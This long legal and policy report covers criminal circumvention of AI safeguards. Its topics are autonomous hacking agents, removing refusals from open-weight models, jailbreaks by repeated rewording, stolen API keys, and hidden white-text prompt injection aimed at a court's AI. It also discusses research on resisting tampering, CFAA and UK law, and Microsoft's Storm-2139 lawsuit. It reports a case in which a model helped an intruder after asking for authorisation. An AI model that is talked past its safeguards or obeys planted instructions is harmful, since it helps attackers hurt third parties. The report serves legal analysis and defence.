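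Other attackers using DeepSeek have had mixed results. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied a Chinese hacker whose agent looked for targets and tried to break into them by itself. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese hacker used DeepSeek to launch autonomous cyberattacks on vulnerable servers* (2026), none of the agent's attacks succeeded. In one session it found 84 servers running a vulnerable program, judged that only one might be open to attack, and failed to break into it. The hacker also attacked more than 460 systems by hand and got into three. Unit 42 was still impressed by how quickly the agent chose targets, which it compared to hundreds of hours of human work.

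Larger groups seem to benefit from that speed. TeamT5 said that state-affiliated Chinese groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began handing routine work to AI, though the groups may also have grown or received new orders in the same period. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, citing research by the security company CrowdStrike, reported that in October 2026 a group used DeepSeek with an automated attack tool to attack more than 200 organisations and breached some of them.

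Malbear and Unit 42 each got their findings because an attacker left a server exposed. The Mexican breach was discovered in the same way, but Anthropic and OpenAI also held records. When an attacker runs a private copy of a model, there may be no second source, so researchers can describe careless attackers in the most detail.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Developers usually teach a model to refuse near the end of training, after it has acquired the knowledge that the refusals protect. Removing the refusals leaves that knowledge in place, as the copy swapped in at Prime Intellect shows. Researchers have tried to make removal harder in two ways.

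One defence is to train the model so that later retraining fails to undo its safeguards. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) reported that its method withstood hundreds of steps of hostile retraining. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) re-examined that method and a similar one, and found that modest changes to the attack could defeat them. Before release, the developer has to anticipate every attack that people might try in the years afterwards.

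The other way is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some of them on data from which they had removed documents about potentially dangerous biology. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training and caused no observed loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as well as models with safeguards added after training.

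The result is strong by the standards of the field, but the attack the model withstood took little computing power. By the formula above, retraining a model of that size on 300 million tokens would take one chip about nine hours. An attacker may find it harder to collect the right text and judge which of it is correct, which takes expertise that most criminals lack.

O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for example through a search tool. This seriously limits filtering as a defence against cyber attacks. Unit 42's hacker had an agent that downloaded attack code from the internet, so it did not need to have learned the code in training. Filtering would also be harder to apply to hacking than to biology, because much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming. It could not prevent fraud, which requires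 no secret knowledge.

In 2026, Rathi and Radford took the idea further in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and filtered individual tokens out of the training data instead of whole documents, which did less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep. Filtering also worked better on larger models. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Their models were small by commercial standards, and nobody knows whether a dangerous subject could be separated from related subjects as cleanly as medicine was.

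Filtering also depends on developers being willing to do it, and it cannot change models that people have already downloaded. Even if the leading developers of open-weight models adopted it tomorrow, criminals could still use models released earlier, though those would fall further behind newer ones over time.

### The case for open release

Open release has large benefits. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) noted that people can adapt the models to their own needs and collaborate on them more easily. A hospital can run one on patient records without sending them to another company. A business does not have to worry that its provider will raise the price or withdraw the model. Outside researchers can examine the weights directly, which they need to do to learn how easily safeguards can be removed. Defenders benefit too. Commercial models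 refused to help Hugging Face's staff examine the commands used in the July attack, but with a model on their own computers, the staff could have decided for themselves whether to allow that use.

Supporters of open release also respond to the crimes described above by pointing out that closed models are misused too. The intruder in Mexico and the GTG-1002 hackers both used Claude. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that the right measure is marginal risk, meaning how much an open model adds to what criminals could already do with closed models, search engines and existing tools. It found that, for most kinds of misuse, the available evidence was not good enough to determine the marginal risk.

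OpenAI applied similar reasoning in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, its own open-weight models. It made altered versions to test how much they could help with biology. The version intended for release had scored zero on one test because it refused to answer. The altered versions could answer difficult written questions but were much worse than human experts at finding faults in laboratory procedures. OpenAI concluded that releasing the models would increase the danger only slightly, partly because another open-weight model already performed about as well.

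That conclusion may have been right for gpt-oss, but the reasoning becomes less reassuring each time a developer repeats it. If every company compares its model only with the last one released, each can truthfully say it has added little, yet after ten releases criminals may have a model that no company would have released in a single step. A better comparison would also consider what defenders have fixed in the meantime.

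The argument from closed models also has a gap, because nobody can cut off someone who misuses a private copy. A developer can postpone a release but cannot reverse it, which favours delay for models with new and dangerous abilities, at least until defenders have had some months to use them. For models that add nothing dangerous to what is already available, the benefits of release seem clearly greater than the harm.

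## How computer-crime statutes apply to circumvention

The intruder in the Mexican case entered government computers without permission, which is a crime in almost every country. A prosecutor could prove that crime without showing that getting past Claude's safeguards was also an offence. The legal status of circumvention matters most when there is nothing else to charge, for example, when a provider catches a subscriber who has obtained an attack program but not yet used it, or when the police find someone who sells altered models but never attacks anyone himself.

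Legislators wrote the hacking laws to address computer break-ins, long before chatbots existed. Lawyers agree on how these laws apply to some ways of getting around a safeguard, but disagree about jailbreaks.

### The elements of the US offence

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Its broadest offence, section 1030(a)(2), covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds their authorised access, and so obtains information. Suppose a paying subscriber asks a hosted model for a program that steals passwords, and when the model refuses, rewords the request until it complies. To convict the subscriber under this section, a prosecutor would have to prove each element of the offence.

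Intent is usually the easiest element to prove. Under the CFAA, courts ask whether the access was the defendant's conscious objective, according to Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar in *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (2024). The defendant need not have planned any harm. Someone who gets a forbidden answer by accident lacks intent, but a long series of reworded requests is good evidence of it.

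The subscriber must also have accessed a computer. A federal appeals court defined access in August 2026 as entering a computer system, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The subscriber enters the provider's computers with every request. Those computers are also "protected", as the statute requires, because courts apply that term to practically anything connected to the internet.

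That leaves two elements in dispute. The subscriber had permission to use the model, so the prosecutor must show that the jailbreak exceeded that permission. The prosecutor must also show that a program the model had just written counts as information obtained from the provider's computer.

A company can also sue under the CFAA if it can show at least $5,000 of loss within a year. A provider might reach that sum by investigating a serious case, but would struggle to reach it over one conversation.

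The analysis is much simpler for someone who uses a stolen API key. Neither the key's owner nor the provider gave permission, so the access is unauthorised from the first request, whether or not the user attempts a jailbreak. The CFAA also punishes trafficking in passwords and similar information with intent to defraud, which fits the brokers who sell keys. Their customers may say they thought a cheap account was legitimate. That defence is weaker if they deliberately avoided finding out where the account came from, because courts can treat such ignorance as knowledge (Alston & Bird, 2026).

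### The "gates" test in Van Buren v. United States

In 2021, the Supreme Court explained what it means to exceed authorised access. Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had a valid login for a law-enforcement database. He took money to look up a licence plate for a man cooperating with the FBI. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and the Court overturned the conviction by six votes to three.

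In *Van Buren v. United States*, Justice Barrett wrote for the majority that the test is whether the gates are up or down. The Disruptive Competition Project's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes her explanation that a person either can or cannot enter a computer system, and either can or cannot enter particular areas within it. Van Buren's login opened the database, so he did not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by using it for a corrupt reason. Similarly, a hotel guest whose key card opens the gym does not break in by going there to sell watches, though the hotel may throw him out. He would break in if he entered an area his card does not open, such as the staff office.

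The Court feared that the government's reading would turn millions of ordinary people into criminals for breaking workplace computer rules. Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law* describes another objection, that guilt would depend on how an employer worded its policy. The same search could be a crime or not depending on whether the policy banned "using" the database for private purposes or "accessing" it for them. Before the decision, the risk to researchers depended on where in the country a case came up, as *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) found.

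The same reasoning protects a subscriber who breaks a model's terms of use. If the terms forbid malware but the model writes it at the first request, the subscriber has not bypassed a gate. But this protection is incomplete. The Court left open whether a written rule can ever close a gate, according to *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025), a critique by the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF). Akin Gump adds that the Court did not say how someone must get around a gate to violate the statute.

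### Whether a refusal is a gate

Lawyers often call jailbreaks "prompt injection", but they also use that term for a different attack, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or email that another person's model will later read.

Kilovaty (2024) makes the best-known argument that a jailbreak is hacking, in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*. He reads *Van Buren* as a test of whether code blocks a person's access to part of a computer. He argues that a model's content restrictions are also code, so anyone who knowingly gets around them has bypassed that kind of barrier.

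Kilovaty compares jailbreaking an AI model to database injection, in which someone types commands into a box meant for ordinary input, such as a search term, and a badly written program carries them out. The attacker can read or change records that the website would never show a visitor. The legal scholar Orin Kerr considers database injection unauthorised and illegal. Kilovaty thinks the law should treat a jailbreak the same way, since both attacks get a system to do something its code normally prevents.

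The comparison fits some jailbreaks much better than others. A user who gets a model to reveal confidential instructions from the company that runs it, or another customer's data, has taken existing information that its owner was withholding. The subscriber with the password stealer has taken no such information, because the program did not exist until the model wrote it.

A model's refusal is also a different kind of barrier from a password check. Kerr distinguishes a real barrier from a speed bump, and Kilovaty accepts that it is hard to say which one a model's restrictions are. A password check verifies the user's identity and keeps out everyone who fails, whereas a model judges each request separately and may refuse a request once and grant it the next time. Bush and Gray note in *Prompt Injection Hacking* that language models have no enforced boundary between the operator's instructions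 and the material they are given to read. This weakness makes jailbreaks possible, and also harder to prosecute, because a boundary that nothing enforces is unlikely to count as a gate.

A separate filter that blocks a request before it reaches the model still screens what people ask for rather than who they are, although it looks more like a barrier. A subscriber who gets past it is using the same input box as before.

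Kilovaty argues that whether a computer stored an answer or composed it on the spot should make little difference to whether the user has obtained information. The word "information" is broad enough to include generated text, but the definition of exceeding authorised access is narrower. It covers information "in the computer" that the user is not entitled to obtain (quoted in Gibson Dunn, 2021). A court could hold that a program the model has not yet written is not in the computer, or that it is, because the weights contain the knowledge needed to write it. The first reading is closer to how people normally use the words.

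Kilovaty also asks how a court would value such information, because obtaining more than $5,000 worth turns a misdemeanour into a felony. Prosecutors could usually avoid the question, because the offence is also a felony if the offender acts for financial gain or to further another crime, as most criminals who jailbreak a model do.

Albert and colleagues are more cautious than Kilovaty. They think one can plausibly argue that jailbreaks violate the CFAA, but that the answer depends on what counts as an "area" of an AI system. The input box and the model behind it might be separate areas, or they might be a single area that every subscriber may enter.

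Van Buren can be read to support either answer to whether jailbreaking exceeds authorized access. Some passages describe exceeding access as entering a forbidden part of the computer. On that reading, a jailbreaker resembles a thief who tricks someone behind a closed door into revealing a secret, which is wrong but doesn't involve going in. Other passages speak of obtaining information from areas that are off limits, which could include information that a user coaxes out without entering anywhere new.

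The first reading seems more likely to prevail for ordinary jailbreaks. The Supreme Court was worried about making criminals of people who use a computer they are allowed to use, and courts traditionally resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The Justice Department's May 2022 charging policy also makes a prosecution less likely. Under it, prosecutors should charge someone with exceeding access only when code or configuration divides the computer into areas and the owner has unconditionally barred the defendant from one of them. A provider whose model answers most programming questions and refuses some would have trouble identifying an area from which the user was barred.

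*Hacking Generative AI* (Kilovaty, 2025) argues that jailbreaking amounts to access in excess of authorisation, but that prosecutors should charge only a limited set of harmful and dangerous cases. This would spare most hobbyists. But in *Van Buren*, the government offered a similar assurance that prosecutors would use their power sparingly, and the Supreme Court gave it little weight.

The CFAA also has offences based on damage. One punishes intentionally damaging a computer by sending it a command, whether or not the sender was authorised to access it. Albert and colleagues think this offence rarely applies to jailbreaks, because courts generally do not regard leaking information as damage. It could apply to a jailbreak that crashed the provider's service.

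Hidden instructions in a web page or email raise another difficulty, because the person whose model reads the page innocently does the accessing, while the attacker only publishes text. *Ignore Prior Instructions* argues that on a strict reading of Van Buren such an attack can succeed without anyone exceeding their authorised access. An attacker who uses the attack to take money or files has still committed other crimes.

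Fraud law helps fill these gaps in the CFAA. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) points out that wire fraud, the federal crime of cheating people by electronic means, could cover many attacks that cause financial loss even when the CFAA does not. Wire fraud requires a scheme to take money or property, so it applies less well to people who only want a model to produce forbidden text.

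British courts may have more room to convict. Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, guilt depends partly on whether a person had consent for access "of the kind in question" to a program or data. In 1999 the House of Lords applied the Act to an American Express employee who was able to view customer accounts but looked at some that weren't assigned to her. A prosecutor could argue by analogy that a provider consents to some kinds of use but not others. The prosecutor would also have to prove that the user knew there was no consent, and a refusal in plain English might help to show that.

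### What courts have said since

The most important recent ruling concerns Perplexity, an AI company whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things on request. Amazon sued under the CFAA, and a district court ordered Perplexity to stop. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, McCarthy (2026) recalled calling that decision "a shockingly poor effort". On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set the order aside.

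The court held that the customer was probably the one who accessed Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. It noted that the customer's own computer sends screenshots to Perplexity, receives instructions and communicates with Amazon, so Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Cooley notes that a more independent agent, or one that connected from its developer's servers, might lead to a different result. The ruling is also preliminary, since the case has not gone to trial.

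The court's definition of access as entering a computer supports the narrower reading of Van Buren only slightly, because the judges were deciding who had entered Amazon's system and had no reason to consider whether a chatbot has separate areas. The court also treated the assistant as a tool, which is more useful to prosecutors because it suggests that someone who directs an agent to break into a company's computers has personally accessed them.

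Three lawsuits by OpenEvidence, whose AI product answers doctors' medical questions, came closer to the legal question about jailbreaks. In February 2025, OpenEvidence accused its competitor Pathway Medical of violating the CFAA and other laws by using stolen credentials and dozens of manipulative requests to extract trade secrets. Pathway replied that it had obtained nothing and was only comparing products, according to Beck Reed Riden's *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law*.

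OpenEvidence withdrew the case in October 2025 after another competitor, Doximity, bought Pathway. It withdrew "without prejudice", so it can bring the same claims again, and it planned to pursue them against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). The withdrawal left unresolved whether a jailbreak is hacking. OpenEvidence settled a third case, against Veracity Health, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025).

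In the Doximity case, OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret claim and turned to claims of unauthorised access and unfair business conduct. Bush and Gray report that the parties had paused the case for mediation by July 2026. Even a judgment might not have settled whether prompting alone can count as unauthorised access, because OpenEvidence also alleged that senior executives had posed as physicians to get in. Lying to pass an identity check is closer to traditional hacking than entering prompts is.

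Trade-secret law may suit such companies better than the CFAA. It forbids taking secrets by "improper means", which can include conduct that breaks no other law. Bush and Gray think existing cases favour applying it to people who trick a model into revealing its confidential instructions, though no court had definitively decided the point. It would not help against someone who wants malware, since malware is not the provider's secret.

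Courts can punish some manipulation without any of these statutes. In May 2026 a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers about $16,500 for hiding instructions to the court's AI system in a petition, using white text on a white background. The system detected the text and ignored it. The court held that inserting the text breached the lawyers' duty of good faith, whether or not it worked. Courts have that power over lawyers who appear before them, but an anonymous subscriber owes them no such duty.

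### Misuse-of-tools offences

Many countries also criminalise making, supplying or possessing a tool meant for committing computer crimes. The police can use these offences before anyone has attacked a computer, so the offences could apply to a model that nobody has yet used for harm.

The main international law against tools for computer crime is Article 6 of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty that binds around 80 countries. It requires them to criminalise producing, selling, obtaining or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for certain computer crimes. The person must also intend someone to use it for such a crime. The article also covers passwords and access codes, which would include stolen API keys. It excludes tools that people make or hold for authorised testing or protection.

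The drafters considered banning only tools with no legitimate use, but decided that prosecutors would almost never be able to prove that a tool had none. They also rejected a ban on every tool a hacker might use, because system administrators need many of the same programs. They compromised on the word "primarily", which their explanatory report says will usually exclude tools with both lawful and criminal uses.

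Article 11 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which opened for signature in October 2025, contains an offence that closely matches one in the Budapest Convention. The UN convention takes effect only after 40 states ratify it. It could then extend the offence to countries that never joined the Budapest Convention, although states may opt out of most of Article 11.

Under section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act, it is an offence to make, adapt or supply an article intending it to be used for a computer crime, or to supply one believing it is likely to be used that way. The article doesn't have to be designed primarily for crime. An "article" can be a program or data, which seems to include a model's weights. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

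Removing the safeguards from a general model does not obviously make it a tool "designed or adapted primarily" for crime. A prosecutor could argue that the change has a harmful purpose because it affects only the model's refusal to help with harmful requests. But the altered model can still be used to write letters and correct homework, and some people remove refusals because they write violent fiction or investigate attacks.

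The German Constitutional Court considered similar wording in 2009. The manager of a security company and others had complained that a new German offence would make their normal tools illegal. The court refused to take up their complaints because it thought the offence did not threaten them. The judges reasoned that a program had to have been developed or modified for crime, that this purpose had to be objectively apparent, and that being useful to criminals was not enough.

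By that standard, a model with its refusals removed would probably not qualify on its own. That changes if the person who modified it also trains it on stolen passwords and attack programs, connects it to software that scans for victims, and advertises it to criminal hackers. Each step makes crime a larger part of the product's purpose. Evidence of these steps would also help prove intent, which the treaties require separately.

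The British offence could go further. Taken literally, its words about belief would cover someone who publishes an altered model for free, with no criminal purpose, but believes that some of the thousands who download it are likely to use it for hacking. They might also cover the website that hosts the model and the publisher of an ordinary security program. In its guidance, the Crown Prosecution Service narrows the offence by telling prosecutors to consider whether the maker developed the article for crime and how widely people use it lawfully. That gives honest publishers some comfort, but they have to rely on a prosecutor's judgment.

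These offences also apply only to tools for particular crimes. Article 6 covers tools for breaking into computers, intercepting communications, and interfering with data or systems. It doesn't cover a model altered to write scam letters, because fraud is in a different part of the treaty. British law covers that model through the Fraud Act 2006, which punishes making or supplying articles for use in fraud with up to ten years in prison, compared with a maximum of two years for hacking tools.

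The United States has no general offence of this kind. When it joined the Budapest Convention, it reserved the right not to apply parts of Article 6 to tools for damaging data or systems. US prosecutors can charge someone who sells passwords, conspires with a hacker or helps a hacker commit a crime. Someone who makes a dangerous tool alone and keeps it is harder to charge.

### Section 1201 and the limits of copyright law

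Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids people to circumvent technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, or to supply tools designed for doing so. Its wording may at first seem to fit AI safeguards, but Congress passed it in 1998 to protect works such as encrypted films. A wilful violation for financial gain can be a crime.

In 2024, AI researchers asked the US Copyright Office for an exemption from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act so that they could test models without fear of breaking it. The Office refused because it thought the law did not apply to most of what they do. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, whose partner organisation had lobbied for that clarification, the Office said that using jailbreaks, opening new accounts after a ban, and getting round limits on how quickly users can send requests do not violate section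 1201 by themselves. Other methods, such as breaking encryption, may still be illegal.

The Copyright Office's reasoning also helps criminals, since section 1201 doesn't distinguish between a researcher's jailbreak and a thief's. This is a limited concern because the law was never a sensible way to punish malware. It covers safeguards that protect copyrighted works, not ones that stop a model from explaining how to steal passwords.

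Later cases on scraping, the automated copying of websites, distinguish between asking scrapers to stay away and blocking them. In December 2025, a New York judge ruled that OpenAI had not violated section 1201 by ignoring robots.txt, a file that asks automated programs to stay away from a website but does not block them (Sookman, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, 2025). In a 2026 case, however, a court treated SearchGuard, a Google system that actively blocks scrapers, as an access control (Loeb & Loeb, *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC*, 2026). The court let Reddit continue with a claim against a company that allegedly supplied the means of getting past SearchGuard.

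That court also distinguished controls on access to a work from controls on what people do with it afterwards. Most AI safeguards fit neither description well. They let every subscriber in and then restrict what the model will produce. A measure that stopped a model from reproducing a copyrighted novel might be an exception.

### The gap around private computers

The CFAA punishes entering a computer without permission, so it does not cover someone who alters a downloaded model on his own machine. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) cites a legal guide for researchers, which states that work that accesses only one's own devices does not violate the CFAA. The same rule applies to fraudsters, and to building a model without safeguards on one's own computers.

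| Route | CFAA | Misuse-of-tools offences in the treaties and the UK | Section 1201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak from one's own account | Unsettled; probably no offence for most jailbreaks | Possible for someone who supplies a jailbreak as a tool for break-ins | Does not apply, in the Copyright Office's view |
| Use or sale of stolen access | Offence | Covers keys and passwords that people trade for unauthorised access | Unsettled |
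| Altering a downloaded model | No offence on one's own computer | Offence if the person intends it for computer crime; the treaties also require that this be the tool's primary purpose | Probably does not apply |
| Building a model without safeguards | No offence on one's own computers | Same as for an altered model | Does not apply; there is nothing to circumvent |

The table covers only circumvention. The intruder who replaced a model at Prime Intellect with an altered copy had no permission to change anything on the company's computers, even if whoever first altered the copy broke no law. Someone who broke into a developer's network and stole its private weights would also commit an ordinary hacking offence.

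Developers of many open-weight models try to fill the gap with licences that forbid harmful uses. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that these terms are enforceable. A licence normally depends on copyright, and a model's weights may be the kind of functional information that copyright does not protect. If so, the terms may still work as a contract, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so it would not bind someone who simply gets an altered copy from a stranger.

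Henderson and Lemley also found that developers had suspended accounts, but none had tried to enforce its terms against users in court. They would rather have legislatures define and ban harmful uses than leave companies to do it through contracts. Such a law would apply to everyone, including people who never accepted any terms.

The gap is less serious for crimes that need a victim. A fraudster with an altered model still has to deceive somebody, and fraud is illegal whatever software he uses. In Britain the police can act before anyone is harmed if someone adapts a model intending to use it to break into a computer, because that is already an offence, but it is hard to detect. A new offence of altering models would be just as hard to detect, and it would also cover writers and security staff who alter them for good reasons.

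### Honest testers and the case for a safe harbour

The CFAA makes no exception for security researchers, and Albert and colleagues conclude that good motives are not a defence. If a jailbreak exceeds authorised access, a researcher who reports the weakness to the provider has committed the same offence as someone who uses it to steal. Researchers can avoid this problem by getting the company's permission first, but that lets the company choose who tests it.

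The Justice Department's 2022 policy reduces the legal risk to security researchers by saying that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. EFF welcomed the policy but pointed out that it is only a promise of restraint. A later administration can withdraw it, and it does not prevent prosecutions under state law or lawsuits by companies.

AI companies have already described unwelcome use as hacking. When The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, OpenAI told the court that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT with deceptive prompts. OpenAI was asking the court to dismiss the newspaper's claims, not alleging a violation of the CFAA. But a graduate student who receives a letter accusing them of hacking may switch to another research topic. Albert and colleagues cite research finding that such threats discourage people from looking for weaknesses.

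The policy also covers only security research, but people test models for other faults, such as discrimination, false medical advice or generating sexual images of real people. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that existing protections may not extend to this work. If a tester shows that a model gives worse advice to women, the public should know about it, but the fault is arguably not a security flaw.

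Twenty-three AI experts published a proposal in March 2024 for a safe harbour, a guarantee that people who follow certain rules will not face legal action. More than 350 others signed an open letter in support. The Justice Department and members of Congress also wrote to the Copyright Office supporting specific protection for AI research. EFF wants Congress to go further and rewrite the CFAA so that it covers only malicious break-ins.

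A safe harbour has to keep out criminals who call themselves researchers. It should not rely on what they say at the time, since Claude asked the Mexican intruder for evidence of authorisation and still ended up helping. It should rely on conduct, which is harder to fake. A genuine tester can stop once the weakness is clear, keep away from other people's data and accounts, and tell the provider promptly. Someone who jailbreaks a model and then uses the results against a tax office has done none of these things. A statutory defence based on these criteria would hinder prosecutors very little, because they have shown little interest in charging the people it would protect.

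### Free speech and the publication of code

Unlike the laws discussed so far, which punish what people do to computers, a ban on publishing jailbreaks or altered models would punish what people tell others, so in the United States it would raise free-speech questions under the First Amendment.

US courts accept that computer code can be speech. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website, but export rules restricted them. In his case, a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, the form of a program that people write and read, because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

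A year later another appeals court set a limit in a case against the hacker magazine 2600, which had published a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. Film studios had sued under section 1201. The court agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. Under the court's test, such a law must serve a substantial government interest unrelated to suppressing speech and must not restrict substantially more speech than necessary.

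A research paper that explains why a safeguard fails is much closer to Junger's case. People learn from reading it, and developers use such papers to repair safeguards. A law against publishing it would face serious constitutional problems.

Altered weights are closer to the DVD program, and perhaps even further from ordinary speech. They consist of billions of numbers that nobody can read as an argument, and most people download them to run them. But researchers do study weights directly, so publishing them can also serve the exchange of ideas. A court that followed the DVD case would probably allow some restrictions on altered weights, but it would ask why a narrower rule, such as one limited to people with criminal intent, was not enough.

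Intent has been decisive even in a case about a printed book. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book. Few publishers would concede that, but someone who advertises an altered model to hackers makes much the same admission.

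## Lawsuits, prosecutions and takedowns so far

Few courts have ruled on how these laws apply to people who get round AI safeguards. In the United States, the most thorough attempt to get a ruling is Microsoft's lawsuit against the Storm-2139 resellers. Chinese courts have sent developers to prison.

### Microsoft's case against Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using API keys stolen from several corporate customers to make forbidden images. The keys gave access to its Azure OpenAI Service, through which businesses pay to use OpenAI's models. Microsoft cancelled the keys, and in December it sued ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia.

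Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* sorts the members of Storm-2139 by role. Creators wrote the software for exploiting the stolen access. Providers adapted and supplied it, often at several price levels. Users then made the images, many of them sexual pictures of celebrities who had not consented.

By February 2025 Microsoft said it had identified some of these people. In its *Amended Complaint* (2025), it named four men. It alleged that one, apparently living in Hong Kong, was a creator and that the other three, who appear to live in Iran, Britain and Vietnam, were providers. Microsoft also accused a person in Austria and seven users whose real names it did not yet know.

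Three of the users, in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, do not seem to have made anything that broke Microsoft's content rules, but Microsoft sued them for using stolen access. On that theory, someone who used stolen access only to request harmless images would also be liable.

The complaint contains seven legal claims:

| Claim | What Microsoft alleges | Against whom |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Entering its computers without authorisation, causing damage and loss | Everyone except the man in Hong Kong |
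| Section 1201, circumvention | Getting past the controls on its copyrighted software | Everyone except the man in Hong Kong |
| Section 1201, trafficking | Supplying tools designed for that purpose | The four named men and the person in Austria |
| Trademark law | Making or spreading harmful images that carried Microsoft's name | The men in Iran, Britain and Vietnam, the person in Austria and four users |
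| Racketeering law | Running a joint enterprise through wire fraud and fraud with stolen credentials | Everyone except the three users who broke no content rules |
| Trespass, under Virginia law | Interfering with its computers | Everyone except the man in Hong Kong |
| Interference with contracts, under Virginia law | Using up credit that its customers had paid for | Everyone except the man in Hong Kong |

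The defendants had no permission to use the service at all, so the CFAA claim avoids the dispute over whether a model's refusal is a gate. Microsoft calls its login checks "authentication gates", echoing the Supreme Court's language in *Van Buren*. To meet the statute's $5,000 loss requirement, Microsoft counts the months its staff and lawyers spent investigating and the value of the service the defendants took.

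Only the circumvention claim under section 1201 treats bypassing a safeguard as a wrong in itself. Microsoft argues that its content filters are creative works under copyright law, and that the defendants bypassed them to reach otherwise closed parts of its software. It asks for between $200 and $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts, which comes to between $500,000 and $6.25 million, and the same amount again for trafficking.

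The argument is stronger for the stolen keys, which control who may use the software, than for the filters. The filters were meant to stop harmful images, so it is a stretch to say they protected the copyright in Microsoft's code. The Copyright Office's 2024 view of jailbreaks also weakens that claim.

The trademark claim arose from a hidden label that Microsoft's service puts in every image as a safety measure. The label shows that a computer made the image and names Microsoft as the source, so the abusive pictures carried the company's name. The racketeering claim is attractive because a plaintiff who wins one can collect three times its losses plus its legal fees.

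### The seizure and what followed

Microsoft had to explain why a court in Virginia had power over a man in Iran. It pointed out that two organisations in Reston, Virginia, manage all web addresses ending in .org and .net, and that the group had used both kinds. The group had also saved its images on an Amazon computer in the state. Microsoft argued that if those links were too weak, the defendants' dealings with American companies would let any federal court hear the case.

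A court can give orders to companies in Virginia even if no defendant ever appears. The judge let Microsoft seize a website that the group relied on, first under a temporary order and then under an injunction meant to last until the case ended. Microsoft had filed its complaint under seal, and the court did not unseal it until January 2025, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. Sealing a complaint stops defendants from moving a website before anyone can seize it.

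The seizure also produced leads. Members of the group speculated online about who the unnamed defendants were, and some suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. One sender claimed that a single reselling service had more than 3,500 users, but this is weak evidence because the sender was anonymous and wanted someone else to take the blame. Other members published the lawyers' names, personal details and, in some cases, photographs.

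In February 2025 Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals to police in the United States and abroad. In a referral, a company gives the authorities evidence and asks them to act, but they decide whether to. Microsoft had traced two members to Illinois and Florida and withheld their names to avoid disrupting possible investigations. It also dropped its claims against the one in Illinois but kept the right to bring them again. Civil and criminal cases about the same events can interfere with each other, because a defendant who fears prosecution may refuse to answer questions in the civil case.

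The outcome is unclear. Law360's public page on the case, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), showed no judgment as of December 2025. As of July 2026, Microsoft's list of its operations, *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, mentioned the seizure but no judgment or arrest. Microsoft would probably have mentioned an arrest, as it does for other cases on the list. In November 2024 it seized 240 web addresses from a group that sold kits for stealing passwords, and in February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two to three years in prison. Police in Nigeria made arrests three months after Microsoft acted against a similar business, RaccoonO365, which had added an AI service to its kits.

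If the defendants never respond, Microsoft can ask the court for a default judgment. It won one, along with a permanent injunction, in *Microsoft Corporation v. John Does 1-2* (2021), a hacking case in the same Virginia court. Microsoft could use such a judgment to keep seizing the group's websites, but it would have little hope of collecting damages in Iran. The judgment would also do little to settle the law on safeguards, because although the judge would check that Microsoft's claims were legally sound, nobody would argue that a content filter is not an access control.

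### Convictions in China and Japan

Alien Chat was a Chinese app that let users talk to fictional companions. Its makers connected it to a language model from outside China, in breach of Chinese rules, and bypassed the model's limits on sexual content. It launched in 2023 and closed in April 2024, when police arrested two people behind it after complaints from users. By then it had about 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, and had collected 3.63 million yuan (about €445,000) in fees.

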